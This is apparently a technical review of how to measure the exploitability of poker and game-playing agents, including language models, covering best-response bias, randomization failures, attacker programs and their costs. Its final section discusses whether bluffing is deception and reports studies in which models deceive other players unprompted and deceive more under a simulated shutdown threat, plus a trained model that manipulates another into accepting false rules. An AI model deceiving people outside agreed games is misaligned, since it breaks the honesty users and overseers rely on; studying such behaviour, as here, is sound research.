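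The bias arises because the evaluator uses the same data to choose the best response and to score it, so the response exploits accidents in the sample as well as the model's real habits. The evaluator can remove the bias by splitting the model's replies at random, choosing the response using one half, and calculating its winnings against the frequencies in the other half. For a perfect player, the result averages zero, because no response gains anything against equilibrium play. Individual results will sometimes be negative, and the evaluator has to keep them, since replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

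Splitting the data instead biases the estimate downward when the model does make errors, because a response chosen from limited data may not be the best one. For example, a model that bluffs with 40% of its jacks has a true exploitability of 0.022. With 25 observations in the first half, the evaluator will wrongly conclude about 27% of the time that the model bluffs too rarely, and will choose a response that loses 0.022. The split estimate therefore averages only 0.010. Since the simple estimate is too high on average and the split estimate too low, it makes sense to publish both.

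Bowling and colleagues used a similar split to group human players by skill. They ranked 821 people on some of their hands against a poker program and measured each group's losses on the rest, so that luck in the ranking hands would not make the top group look stronger than it was.

### Can models randomize?

Equilibrium play in Kuhn poker requires an agent to mix its actions, and language models are very bad at this. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests at each probability. All eight almost always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. For example, when the requested probability of a "1" was 49%, they answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum made almost no difference.

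Foster found that the problem persisted in models available in November 2026. When reasoning was on and the probabilities were unequal, four of his six models chose the more likely option every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, where correct mixing would have produced about 166. Reasoning made one model worse, raising Qwen3.8's average error from 9.1 percentage points to 18.4.

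The consequences for Kuhn poker are easy to work out. Suppose a model knows the equilibrium perfectly but always takes the more likely action. In the second seat it never bluffs with the jack and never calls with the queen, since the correct probability of each is 1/3. Its exploitability is 2/9 of a chip per hand, as high as that of a player who always bluffs, yet it loses nothing extra to an equilibrium opponent. (This is less than the sum of the two separate figures in the earlier table, because errors interact. The evaluator has to run the tree walk on the whole strategy.)

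An evaluator can separate knowledge from execution by asking the model to write down its probabilities and calculating the exploitability of both that stated strategy and the one it plays. A model that states the right probabilities but plays only the likelier action would score 0 on the stated strategy and 2/9 on the played one. The evaluator can also give the model a source of random numbers for further comparison. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) took this approach, offering models choices that the software had already randomized, so the experiment tested only whether they decided to use them.

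When Foster told his models what probabilities to use, the random number tool cut their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. The results were less consistent when the models had to choose their own strategy in matching pennies. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the payoffs were symmetric, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. In that case, it mostly chose the option with the larger prize.

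Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain from these habits, splitting the replies to each prompt in half as described above. The table gives the gain as a percentage of what the opponent would earn at equilibrium, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
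| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |

All six models were clearly exploitable without the tool. With it, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were not measurably exploitable, although their samples were small. The data do not rule out a gain of up to 14.3% for an opponent who knew Claude's exact probabilities.

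These percentages can't be converted into chips per hand in poker, because Foster's game is not zero-sum and has no cards. A Leduc player can also use private cards in place of random numbers, but Kuhn poker has only one jack, so a player needs real randomness to bluff with it a third of the time.

### Few exact figures for language models

Hardly any published work reports a language model's exact exploitability in Kuhn or Leduc poker, even though a computer can calculate it almost instantly. Researchers who use these games usually report chips won instead.

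Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, had eight models play 100 hands of Leduc against a near-equilibrium program. Every model lost, from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for the small model Qwen2.5-3B. If the standard deviation is about 4 chips per hand, as in the Leduc match that Li and colleagues analysed, the standard error of a 100-hand total is about 40 chips, or somewhat less with the duplicate deals that Dai and colleagues used. The smallest losses are therefore indistinguishable from zero. Even a loss measured precisely as zero would show only that the model made no value errors.

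*EpiAgent* (2026) scores Kuhn players by their chips after five hands. The standard deviation of that total is about 3 chips. A player who never bluffs loses at most 5/9 of a chip on average over five hands, even to a perfect adversary who always acts first, so the score provides almost no information about bluffing. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* reports a figure it calls exploitability for language models, but its games have several players, so the two-player definition does not apply.

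Softmax's ladder for AI programs, OS Poker, comes closest. It includes Kuhn, Leduc and two forms of no-limit hold'em, and entrants write a prompt that Claude plays from. Softmax says it measures exploitability exactly in the two small games and reports it as a calibration number, but its description of the ladder includes no results and does not explain how it obtains Claude's action probabilities. The figure can be exact for a scripted player, such as the Kuhn equilibrium program with α = 1/6 that Softmax supplies. When Claude plays from a prompt, the best-response calculation is still exact, but its input has to be an estimate of Claude's strategy, with the biases described above.

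The ladder ranks players by chips. If a prompt told Claude never to bluff from the second seat, Claude would do as well on average against Softmax's equilibrium program as it would with the correct bluffing rate. It would do worse only against entrants who folded more queens in response.

*Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, an informal note by weyxie, reports the most optimistic results. It describes tests of three Claude models in simplified poker situations, which measured, among other things, losses to equilibrium play and to a best response. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did well on every measure with reasoning and poorly without it, while Haiku 4.5 did poorly either way. The note gives no numbers and leaves unclear whether the models stated their probabilities or acted on them. If they only stated them, the good results would be compatible with Foster's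 finding that models can work out the right mix and then fail to play it.

Evaluators who want to fill this gap should change the game's stakes, because Kuhn's solution is in textbooks and a model may have memorised it. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the source of Foster's game, and in one condition 42% of its replies named one of the economists who devised it. Raising the ante in Kuhn poker from one chip to two, while keeping the bet at one, changes the second player's correct bluffing rate from 1/3 to 1/5. A model that still bluffed 1/3 of the time would probably be recalling the standard game.

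*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a scale for judging exploitability results in Leduc. The worst possible strategy is exploitable by about 6.1 chips per hand. Strategies with many small errors but no single blunder still lost 0.20 to 1.84 chips per hand to a best response.

### Limit hold'em and the reach of exact calculation

The largest poker game for which researchers have calculated exploitability exactly is two-player limit hold'em. It has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, even after merging those that differ only by a swap of suits. A faster method, published in 2011, made it practical to find a best response to programs that can supply their probabilities quickly. Researchers had thought for years that finding one was impossible in a game this size.

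Bowling and colleagues then came close to solving the game. Their program, Cepheus, played against itself for 68.5 days on 200 computers, or 900 years of work for a single processor core, and reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand. They call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play would be too short to detect the remaining error. At 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, a person would play about 61 million hands in 70 years. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, even a perfect adversary would need an edge of about 1 mbb/hand to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead after that many hands.

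Bowling and colleagues used Cepheus, an almost perfect opponent, to compare the two ways of measuring older programs. The table gives both results in mbb/hand. Each match lasted two million hands.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
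| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although a best response would have won 235 mbb/hand from it, several times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than either version of Polaris did, but was far more exploitable than both. Its designers had built its strategy from separately solved fragments, a method that doesn't guarantee a limit on losses to a best response. CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 lost about the same amount to Cepheus, but Hyperborean 2011 was nearly three times as exploitable.

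Exact calculation is impractical for language models in this game because it requires querying the model in too many situations. At one cent per reply, a single query in each would cost $138 billion, and one reply is not enough to estimate a probability. Even PsOpti4, an ordinary poker program from 2003, acts too slowly for the calculation. In limit hold'em and the much larger no-limit game, evaluators can only search for a counter-strategy that wins a lot from the model. The amount it wins on average is a lower bound on the model's exploitability.

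## Searching for weaknesses in games too large to solve

An attacker is a program designed to beat one particular agent. It follows the rules and can't see the agent's cards, so on average it can't win more than a best response would. If the players alternate seats, an attacker that wins an average of 2 big blinds per hand proves that the agent is exploitable by at least that much. If the attacker loses, the agent may still be exploitable, because a different attacker might win.

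### Local best response

*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, a simple attack on HUNL programs. The attacker needs to know how likely the program is to take each action with every hand it could hold. At each turn, the attacker goes through five steps.

1. Keep a probability for every pair of cards the agent may hold. There are 1,326 pairs in a full deck. After each action by the agent, multiply each pair's probability by the chance that the agent would have acted that way with it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
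2. Calculate *w*, the chance of winning the hand if the remaining public cards come and nobody bets again.
3. Value folding at 0, and calling or checking at *w* × pot − (1 − *w*) × amount to call.
4. For each possible bet *a*, calculate *f*, the chance that the agent folds, and *w*′, the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w*′ × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*′) × (amount to call + *a*)].
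5. Take the action with the highest value.

Suppose the pot on the river is 10 big blinds, the agent has checked, and the attacker's hand beats only 20% of the hands the agent may hold. Checking is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 big blinds. If the agent would fold 70% of its hands to a bet of 10 and win with the rest, betting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the attacker bluffs. If the agent would fold only half its hands, the bluff is worth 0 and the attacker checks. The attacker thus exploits errors in how often the agent takes each action, whereas a fixed equilibrium opponent does not.

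The attack is "local" because it looks only one action ahead. It assumes that no more bets follow, which is often wrong, but this only makes the attacker play worse, so its winnings are still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

### Worse than folding every hand

Lisý and Bowling attacked four programs built for the annual competition. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in 2016, when the winning margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 mbb/hand. The table gives the attacker's best result against each program, with 95% intervals.

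| Program | Loss to the attacker (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| *Always folds* | 750 |

Even at the low end of its interval, Act1 lost 3,180 mbb/hand, more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

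The programs were this weak because their designers had solved a simplified game and used its solution in the real one. The simplified game treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. The attacker distinguishes every hand, so it can profit whenever a program plays two different hands the same way. The programs' opponents in competitions had similar limitations and did not search for these mistakes.

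### When an attack fails

The result depends heavily on which bets the attacker may make and when. Lisý and Bowling also attacked a program that distinguished every hand but had learned to play using only pot-sized and all-in bets. The next table compares it with Slumbot. In the rows marked "last two rounds", the attacker only checked or called before the turn.

| Attacker's options | Slumbot's loss (mbb/hand) | Full-card program's loss (mbb/hand) |
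|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 522 ± 50 | −424 ± 37 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,020 ± 115 | −536 ± 87 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 763 ± 84 | 1,607 ± 76 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 3,763 ± 104 | 2,403 ± 87 |

When the attacker used only the two bets that the full-card program was built to handle, it lost 536 mbb/hand, although an exact best response limited to the same bets would have won 90. When the attacker could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb/hand. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack could easily have concluded that the program had no serious weakness.

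Against Slumbot, local best response did much worse when it could bet in every round. It bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, even when it would earn more by waiting. Against a player who always calls, for example, the best response waits for all the public cards and then goes all-in with the better half of its hands. It wins three quarters of these all-ins. With stacks of 200 big blinds, that earns 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, but 49 when it had to wait for the turn.

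Recent work still reports failed attacks. In *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a hold'em program that played about evenly with a newer version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands. Local best response lost 1,623 ± 159 mbb/hand to their program. A true best response never loses on average over both seats, so this result is no evidence that the new program is harder to exploit than the Slumbot of 2016.

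### Attackers that learn

If the agent's strategy is fixed, beating it is a single-player problem, because the agent is just part of the environment. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error, can then be used to search for a best response without assuming how the betting will continue.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) combines reinforcement learning with search. Before each action, its attacker runs many simulations. In each one, it draws a hand for the agent from the same probabilities that local best response uses, then plays ahead, choosing the agent's actions with the agent's own strategy. A neural network estimates the value of the position where the simulation stops, and is trained on the results of finished games.

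Against an agent that acts at random, this attacker won 98% as much as an exact best response in Leduc and 90% as much in limit hold'em, where local best response won 65% as much. In no-limit hold'em with only pot-sized and all-in bets, the learned attacker won 47.9 big blinds per hand against an agent that calls half the time and raises half the time. Local best response won 24.4. Both targets ignore their cards, so these results don't show how close the method comes to a best response against a strong player.

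Each experiment used about 130 specialised chips, but smaller attackers can also be useful. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) presents Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. Players in this game hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. In most tests, each player has three digits from 1 to 3. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and otherwise pays each of them one unit.

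Dewey and colleagues froze Solly and trained a small neural network for each seat to beat it, over a million steps each. In the two-player game, the networks won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. OpenAI's o3 lost 9 units per 100 hands to Solly, so beating a language model did not mean Solly was hard to exploit. Experienced human players won 4 units per 100 hands, but they played only 100 hands and the standard error was 10, so they may have exploited Solly as well as the networks did or not at all.

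In the three-player game, an attacker facing two copies of Solly won about 1 unit per round against an early version and 0.25 against the later ones, so Solly had become harder for this kind of attacker to beat. A network with layers four times as large did no better, which suggests that network size was not limiting the attacker's winnings. Dewey and colleagues call the result a lower bound because an attacker trained another way might win more.

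### The cost of attacking a language model

Local best response needs the agent's action probabilities for every hand, but a language model returns one action for one hand at a time. Querying it 20 times for each of the 1,326 possible hands takes 26,520 calls for a single public situation, or 19,800 on the river if hands that contain a visible card are left out. Dewey and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 used about 4,000 reasoning tokens per decision in Liar's Poker. At that rate, 26,520 calls would use more than 100 million tokens.

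Attacking over a whole hand takes more computation, because the attacker has to know how the agent would respond to each bet it is considering. Lisý and Bowling estimate that an attack with *n* bet sizes takes up to *n* × 1,326 + 1 times as much computation as ordinary play. The factor is about *n* + 1 for programs that solve a position for all hands at once, but a language model can't do this.

With two bet sizes and 20 queries per hand, the attack could cost up to 53,041 times as much as ordinary play. In Provost and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting cost about 21 cents per hand, so attacking one hand could cost about $11,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1.4 cents per hand, it could cost about $740.

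Two hundred such hands would be enough to detect a weakness as large as Slumbot's. The interval for Slumbot implies a standard deviation of about 19 big blinds per hand, so 200 hands give a standard error of 1.3 big blinds per hand, and a loss of 4 would be three standard errors from zero. But 200 hands could cost $2.2 million for GPT-5.3 and $150,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Estimating the overall chance of a fold takes fewer than twenty queries per hand. One query for each of 1,326 equally likely hands gives a standard error of at most 1.4 percentage points. Repeated queries matter more for tracking which hands the model may hold. If the model bets a hand 10% of the time, a handful of replies will usually include no bets, and the attacker will then wrongly rule out that hand when the model bets.

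Such errors weaken the attack but do not invalidate the lower bound, as long as the action the agent actually plays comes from a fresh query. If the evaluator reused a reply the attacker had already seen, the attacker would know more than a real opponent could.

### Cheaper attacks

**Restricting the bets** an attacker considers reduces computation almost in proportion to the number of bet sizes removed. Pot-sized and all-in bets were enough to expose Slumbot's weaknesses, and an attacker that only checks and calls before the turn has fewer bets to consider and does better. But the same restriction missed the full-card program's largest weakness. A model may also have a weakness that appears only at unusual bet sizes, which are rare in its training data. An evaluator can test for this with little computation by trying a few odd sizes, such as the minimum bet and eight times the pot. Lisý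 and Bowling won 1,849 mbb/hand from the full-card program with just five bet sizes.

**Training an imitation** of the model moves most of the queries to a copy that takes less compute to run. The evaluator records the model's decisions, trains a small network to predict them and develops an attack against that network. Timbers and colleagues suggest this for agents that are slow or that reveal only their actions. The copy will probably miss rare mistakes, such as misread cards, and the attack may exploit errors that only the copy makes, so its winnings against the copy don't bound the original model's exploitability. The evaluator still has to test the finished attack against the original, which only requires playing ordinary hands.

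**Scripted attackers** need no access to the model's probabilities. One script might bet the pot whenever the model checks, while another folds to every large bet on the river. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, compared scripts with learned attackers, using 43 programs that mostly came from old competitions. For each program, they recorded the most that any of the 43 won from it and trained eight learning attackers against it. In matches of 1,000 throws, the best script won 316 points on average and the best learned attacker 420, so the scripts found about 75% as much. Rock-paper-scissors favours scripts because programmers had spent years writing them to beat these programs. In poker, scripts only find the weaknesses that their author thought of.

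Picking the attacker that won the most and reporting those same winnings exaggerates exploitability, just as choosing and scoring a best response on the same replies does. A player who throws at random can't lose on average, but the best of the 43 scripts appeared to win 9 points per match against such a player. The evaluator should therefore measure the chosen attacker's winnings on new hands.

**Another language model**, used as the attacker, can find weaknesses that no script covers. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen and far larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. In their game, two players exchange messages and then divide coins, and a rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the small model began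 to earn more at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, partly by claiming that scissors beats rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano both ran with low reasoning effort, and they might have resisted the attack at higher settings. This game is also not zero-sum, so the attacker's gain does not measure exploitability as defined for poker. A failed attack is especially hard to interpret here, because the attacking model's training may have failed. When Piche and colleagues attacked a model they had trained to reward cooperation and punish greed, the attacker learned to cooperate instead.

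Learned attacks are also expensive against a commercial model. If Solly had been a language model that cost one cent per reply, a million training steps would have cost roughly $10,000 per seat, even though the game is very small.

### Correcting the attacker's luck

An attacker's winnings are as noisy as any other poker score, and often noisier because attackers tend to play large pots. Lisý and Bowling used duplicate deals and averaged over the hands that the agent could have held. Together, the two techniques narrowed their confidence intervals by about 20%, which means the same precision takes about 36% fewer hands.

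Averaging over the agent's hands requires its exact probabilities, so for a language model it is safer to apply AIVAT with the attacker as the known player. The evaluator wrote or trained the attacker and can calculate what it would have done with any other hand. For local best response, this calculation requires no extra queries to the model if the evaluator has stored its replies for all 1,326 hands.

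The correction may remove less noise than it did in the matches against GTO Wizard AI. A value function based on near-equilibrium play gives poor estimates when one player bets unusually, as in the Leduc match against random calls and raises. An evaluator can train a better one on practice hands between the attacker and the model, as long as those hands don't count towards the final result.

The bound to report is the lower end of the corrected interval. If an attacker wins 900 mbb/hand, plus or minus 300, the evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence that the model is exploitable by at least 600 mbb/hand, but no similar calculation gives an upper limit.

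### Agents that remember and adapt

Exploitability is defined for a fixed strategy. A model that sees earlier hands or keeps a notebook may play hand 50 differently because of what happened in the first 49, so an attacker has no fixed per-hand strategy to exploit.

In theory, the evaluator can treat the whole match as one long game. The agent's strategy then specifies its response to every possible history, and a best response maximises winnings over the match. But the number of histories grows too quickly for the evaluator to calculate that best response exactly. In rock-paper-scissors, the last ten rounds alone can unfold in 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways.

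Adapting can also create weaknesses. Caen and colleagues point out that a best response to a mistaken model of the opponent can be highly exploitable. An attacker could fold too often for 30 hands, wait until the agent starts bluffing more, and then call its bluffs. An evaluator who attacks only a fresh copy of the agent would miss this weakness.

Even without memory, a change in the settings can change a model's strategy. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games. In Kuhn poker at temperature 0, OLMo-2-13B ignored its card, always taking the same action from a given seat when it had the same choices. With an earlier version of the prompt, it did so in at most 37% of its decisions. The researchers could test for this behaviour in 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. The model always ignored its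 situation in 16 of them at temperature 0, but in only 5 at temperature 0.2. An attack on one configuration may therefore fail on another, or miss a worse weakness there.

An evaluator can freeze the agent's memory by restoring the same notebook and history before every hand. The agent then has a fixed strategy again, which the evaluator can attack. The result is a valid lower bound on exploitability only for that state of memory. Comparing results for an empty notebook and one written after 100 hands would show whether experience had made the agent easier to exploit by that attack.

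A second approach lets the agent adapt, and the evaluator reports the attacker's winnings by hand number. Suppose an attacker wins 2 big blinds per hand in the first 20 hands and 0.2 per hand after hand 80. The average alone would not show that the agent learned to defend itself. As with Game Arena's episodes, the evaluator has to compute the standard error across whole matches, and so needs many of them.

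Lanctot and colleagues propose reporting both the average result against a varied group of opponents and the largest loss to any one of them. The table gives some of their results in points per 1,000 throws.

| Player | Average result | Largest average loss to one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | +288 | 4 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | +201 | 46 |
| Throws at random | 0 | 9 |
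| Always throws rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Chinchilla received the rules and the history of the match, with no special training. The software took the opponent's throw to which the model gave the highest probability and played the throw that beats it. This method placed fourth among the 43 programs on a combined score, the average result minus the largest loss.

Its largest loss, 46, greatly understates how exploitable it was. The model chose its throws without any randomness, so an adversary with a copy of it could have predicted every throw and won all 1,000. None of the 43 programs could do that. The two figures describe how an adaptive agent performs against a known group of opponents, so an evaluator who publishes them should name the group and not call the second figure the agent's exploitability.

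## What a poker score says about bluffing and deception

A good poker score can suggest that a model bluffs well, that it intends to mislead, or that it would deceive people outside a game. Bluffing well means betting weak hands at the right rate in each situation, which an evaluator can measure from actions alone. Intending to mislead means betting because the model expects the opponent to draw the wrong conclusion, so it depends on why the model acted. A disposition to deceive is a tendency to mislead people when the task does not call for it. Any one of these can be true of a model without the others, and a win rate does not separate a model's bluffs from the rest of its play.

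### Whether a bluff is deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, list a bluff by Pluribus as an example of AI deception. Pluribus made a large bet without the best hand, and its professional opponents folded. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. *AI Deception* (2025), another survey with the same main title, also defines deception without reference to intentions and requires only that the false belief benefit the system.

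Bluffs also meet the stricter definition of deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). Under that definition, one agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it. The paper defines intention by behaviour, so an agent intends an outcome if it would not mind acting differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, a war game, a defender who is seldom weak always defends, and the attacker stays away. This is equilibrium play, and it deceives the attacker whenever the defender is weak.

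By the same reasoning, an equilibrium program for Kuhn poker deceives its opponent whenever it bets a jack and the opponent folds a queen. But that program is a table of probabilities with no representation of what its opponent believes, so a player can meet this definition without thinking about beliefs.

It is also debatable whether an equilibrium opponent ends up with a false belief. In Kuhn poker, a player holding the queen starts out thinking the other player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. After a bet, a player who knows the equilibrium strategy puts the chance of a jack at one in four, which is how often the bettor has one. The bet misleads when the bettor holds the jack, but over many hands the opponent's estimates are correct. The bluffs mainly stop the opponent from learning which card the bettor holds. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone from a true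 belief counts as deception (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008).

Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, call such bluffs a by-product of optimal play. They trained two programs against each other in Leduc with a 52-card deck, then logged 100,000 games. One program used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard way to calculate equilibria, and the other learned the value of each action by trial and error. The CFR program bluffed more often, but both programs' bluffs succeeded at about the same rate.

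Their formal definition requires that the hand be weaker than the average hand an observer would expect the bettor to hold, and that betting earn more than checking or calling. The second condition excludes equilibrium bluffs. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1 chip with a jack whether it bets or checks, so betting earns nothing extra. The first condition is too broad because many hands that a player bets for value are weaker than that player's average betting hand.

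Another objection is that poker players have agreed to bluffing. *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophy paper, still treats bluffing as a kind of deception, but one that is permissible in poker because the players know it is part of the game. Their agreement does weaken any inference from poker to situations where people have not agreed to be misled.

Why a language model makes a bet matters more than whether the bet is labeled a bluff. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a model that produces a falsehood because its training data make that falsehood likely from one that chooses a falsehood in order to mislead. A model might likewise bet a weak hand because it expects its opponent to fold, because players in its training data bet in similar spots, or because it has misread its cards, and the hand history would look the same in all three cases.

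### Deception outside poker

Poker is a poor test of a disposition to deceive because every good player bluffs. A model that bluffs in Game Arena is also partly following instructions, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prompt it to play near-equilibrium poker.

Other games leave models freer to choose whether to deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) gave some models private information and a goal, and never told them to deceive. Every model did, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. When the uninformed players knew that another player had inside information but not which one, deception fell in six of eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

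Rates of deception also depend on the framing. *Lying to Win* (2026) had models play 20 Questions and checked whether their answers contradicted one another. Under a simulated threat of shutdown, deception rose by 42% for Qwen-3-235B and 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o stayed consistent. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a resource game announced with what they did on the next turn. The two differed in 44% of cases when the agents lacked permission to lie and 65% when they had it, though some of these mismatches may have been changes of plan rather than lies.

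*Four Bridges* argues that the dispositions models acquire in training are unlikely to be specific to its game. That is plausible, but framing has large effects, so generalising from any one game calls for caution. None of these studies compares its results with how the same models bluff at poker. A comparison across eight models would need a correlation of at least 0.71 to be statistically significant.

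### Judging bluffs from written reasoning

Singla and colleagues tried to separate deliberate bluffs from accidental ones by reading the models' explanations. In their Poker Arena tournament, seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands. Each model started every session with $1,000, and the blinds rose from $5/$10 to $50/$100. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in total, with a 95% interval of $6,720 to $26,351. Grok 4 came second with $3,705, which could be luck.

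Singla and colleagues also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of play, including bluffing, opponent reading and bet sizing. Grok had the highest average, 0.61, and Claude came fifth with 0.58. They conclude that chip rankings misrepresent the models' abilities. But the intervals for these averages are about 0.17 wide and overlap almost completely, so the data don't show that Claude was worse than Grok on the nine measures.

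The bluffing score counts any bet or raise after the flop with less than a 35% chance of winning as a bluff. It combines four quantities:

score = 0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × board + 0.15 × (0.5 × weak calls / bluffs)

Success is the share of bluffs that made every opponent fold. Intent is the share that a language model judged deliberate. Board is the share made when the public cards favoured a bluff. The last term is the rate of calls with weak hands divided by the rate of bluffs, and it cannot exceed 0.15.

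Grok scored highest, with 0.83, but made only six bluffs, and Singla and colleagues require 20 for full confidence. Four succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate from 22% to 96%. The last term also favors models that bluff less, with full marks for one that never bluffs. If Grok had bluffed twice as often with the same success rate, its score would have dropped by 0.07.

The intent judge, GPT-5.4 mini, decides whether the player's explanation shows awareness that its hand was weak. This rules out some accidental bluffs, but knowing that a hand is weak is different from betting it to mislead. Singla and colleagues say they chose a judge from outside the contestants' model families, but GPT-5.4 was a contestant. The player's explanation, two or three sentences submitted with its action, may also leave out what determined the choice.

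One of the published hands shows that a player can intend to bluff while holding the better hand. Grok had an ace and an eight on a board of 2-10-3-2, wrote that the flop had missed it completely, and bet twice to make DeepSeek fold. DeepSeek had a king and a jack, so Grok was already ahead, and only 6 of the 44 remaining cards would have put DeepSeek ahead.

Singla and colleagues misread another hand, in which Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts on a board with three more hearts. Those five hearts made a flush, as Kimi's output stated, but the paper calls the hand a draw and the claim a hallucination. It also counts Kimi's mention of the ace and king of hearts as an error, although these were correctly named as the cards that could give an opponent a higher flush.

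Half of the opponent-reading score comes from three judges' ratings of how specifically a model describes its opponents. The judges don't check whether the descriptions are true. The other half measures how much the model's actions differ between opponents. This can be based on as few as 20 actions per opponent, so some difference will appear by chance even if the model treats everyone alike. Grok's score of 0.46, the highest, is therefore weak evidence that it understood the other players.

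### Reasoning, facts and actions

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of failure in models' reasoning. Some models relied on rules of thumb instead of game theory. Some got facts wrong, as when GPT-4o called a king and ten weak although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Others acted against their own reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, concluded that it should fold a ten and three but then raised, which would look like a bluff in a hand history.

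GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 pieces of reasoning from each model on each of these points, using a scale from 0 to 2 (best). The table shows the results in Leduc, along with the chips each model won or lost over 100 games against a near-equilibrium program.

| Model | Game theory | Facts | Action matches reasoning | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | −114 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
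| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on expert-style reasoning | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | −24 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −8 |

The third row shows why grading explanations is risky. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of professional-sounding reasoning, then rewarded it for actions that a solver rated highly. The model's game-theory score doubled and passed o4-mini's, but its factual accuracy improved only slightly. In one hand, it described calling as optimal when calling was not legal.

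Their check of the judge was also weak. They had GPT-5 write 20 professional-style explanations, and the judge gave every one full marks, but a judge that gave full marks to everything would also have passed. A better check would include flawed explanations that human experts had scored independently.

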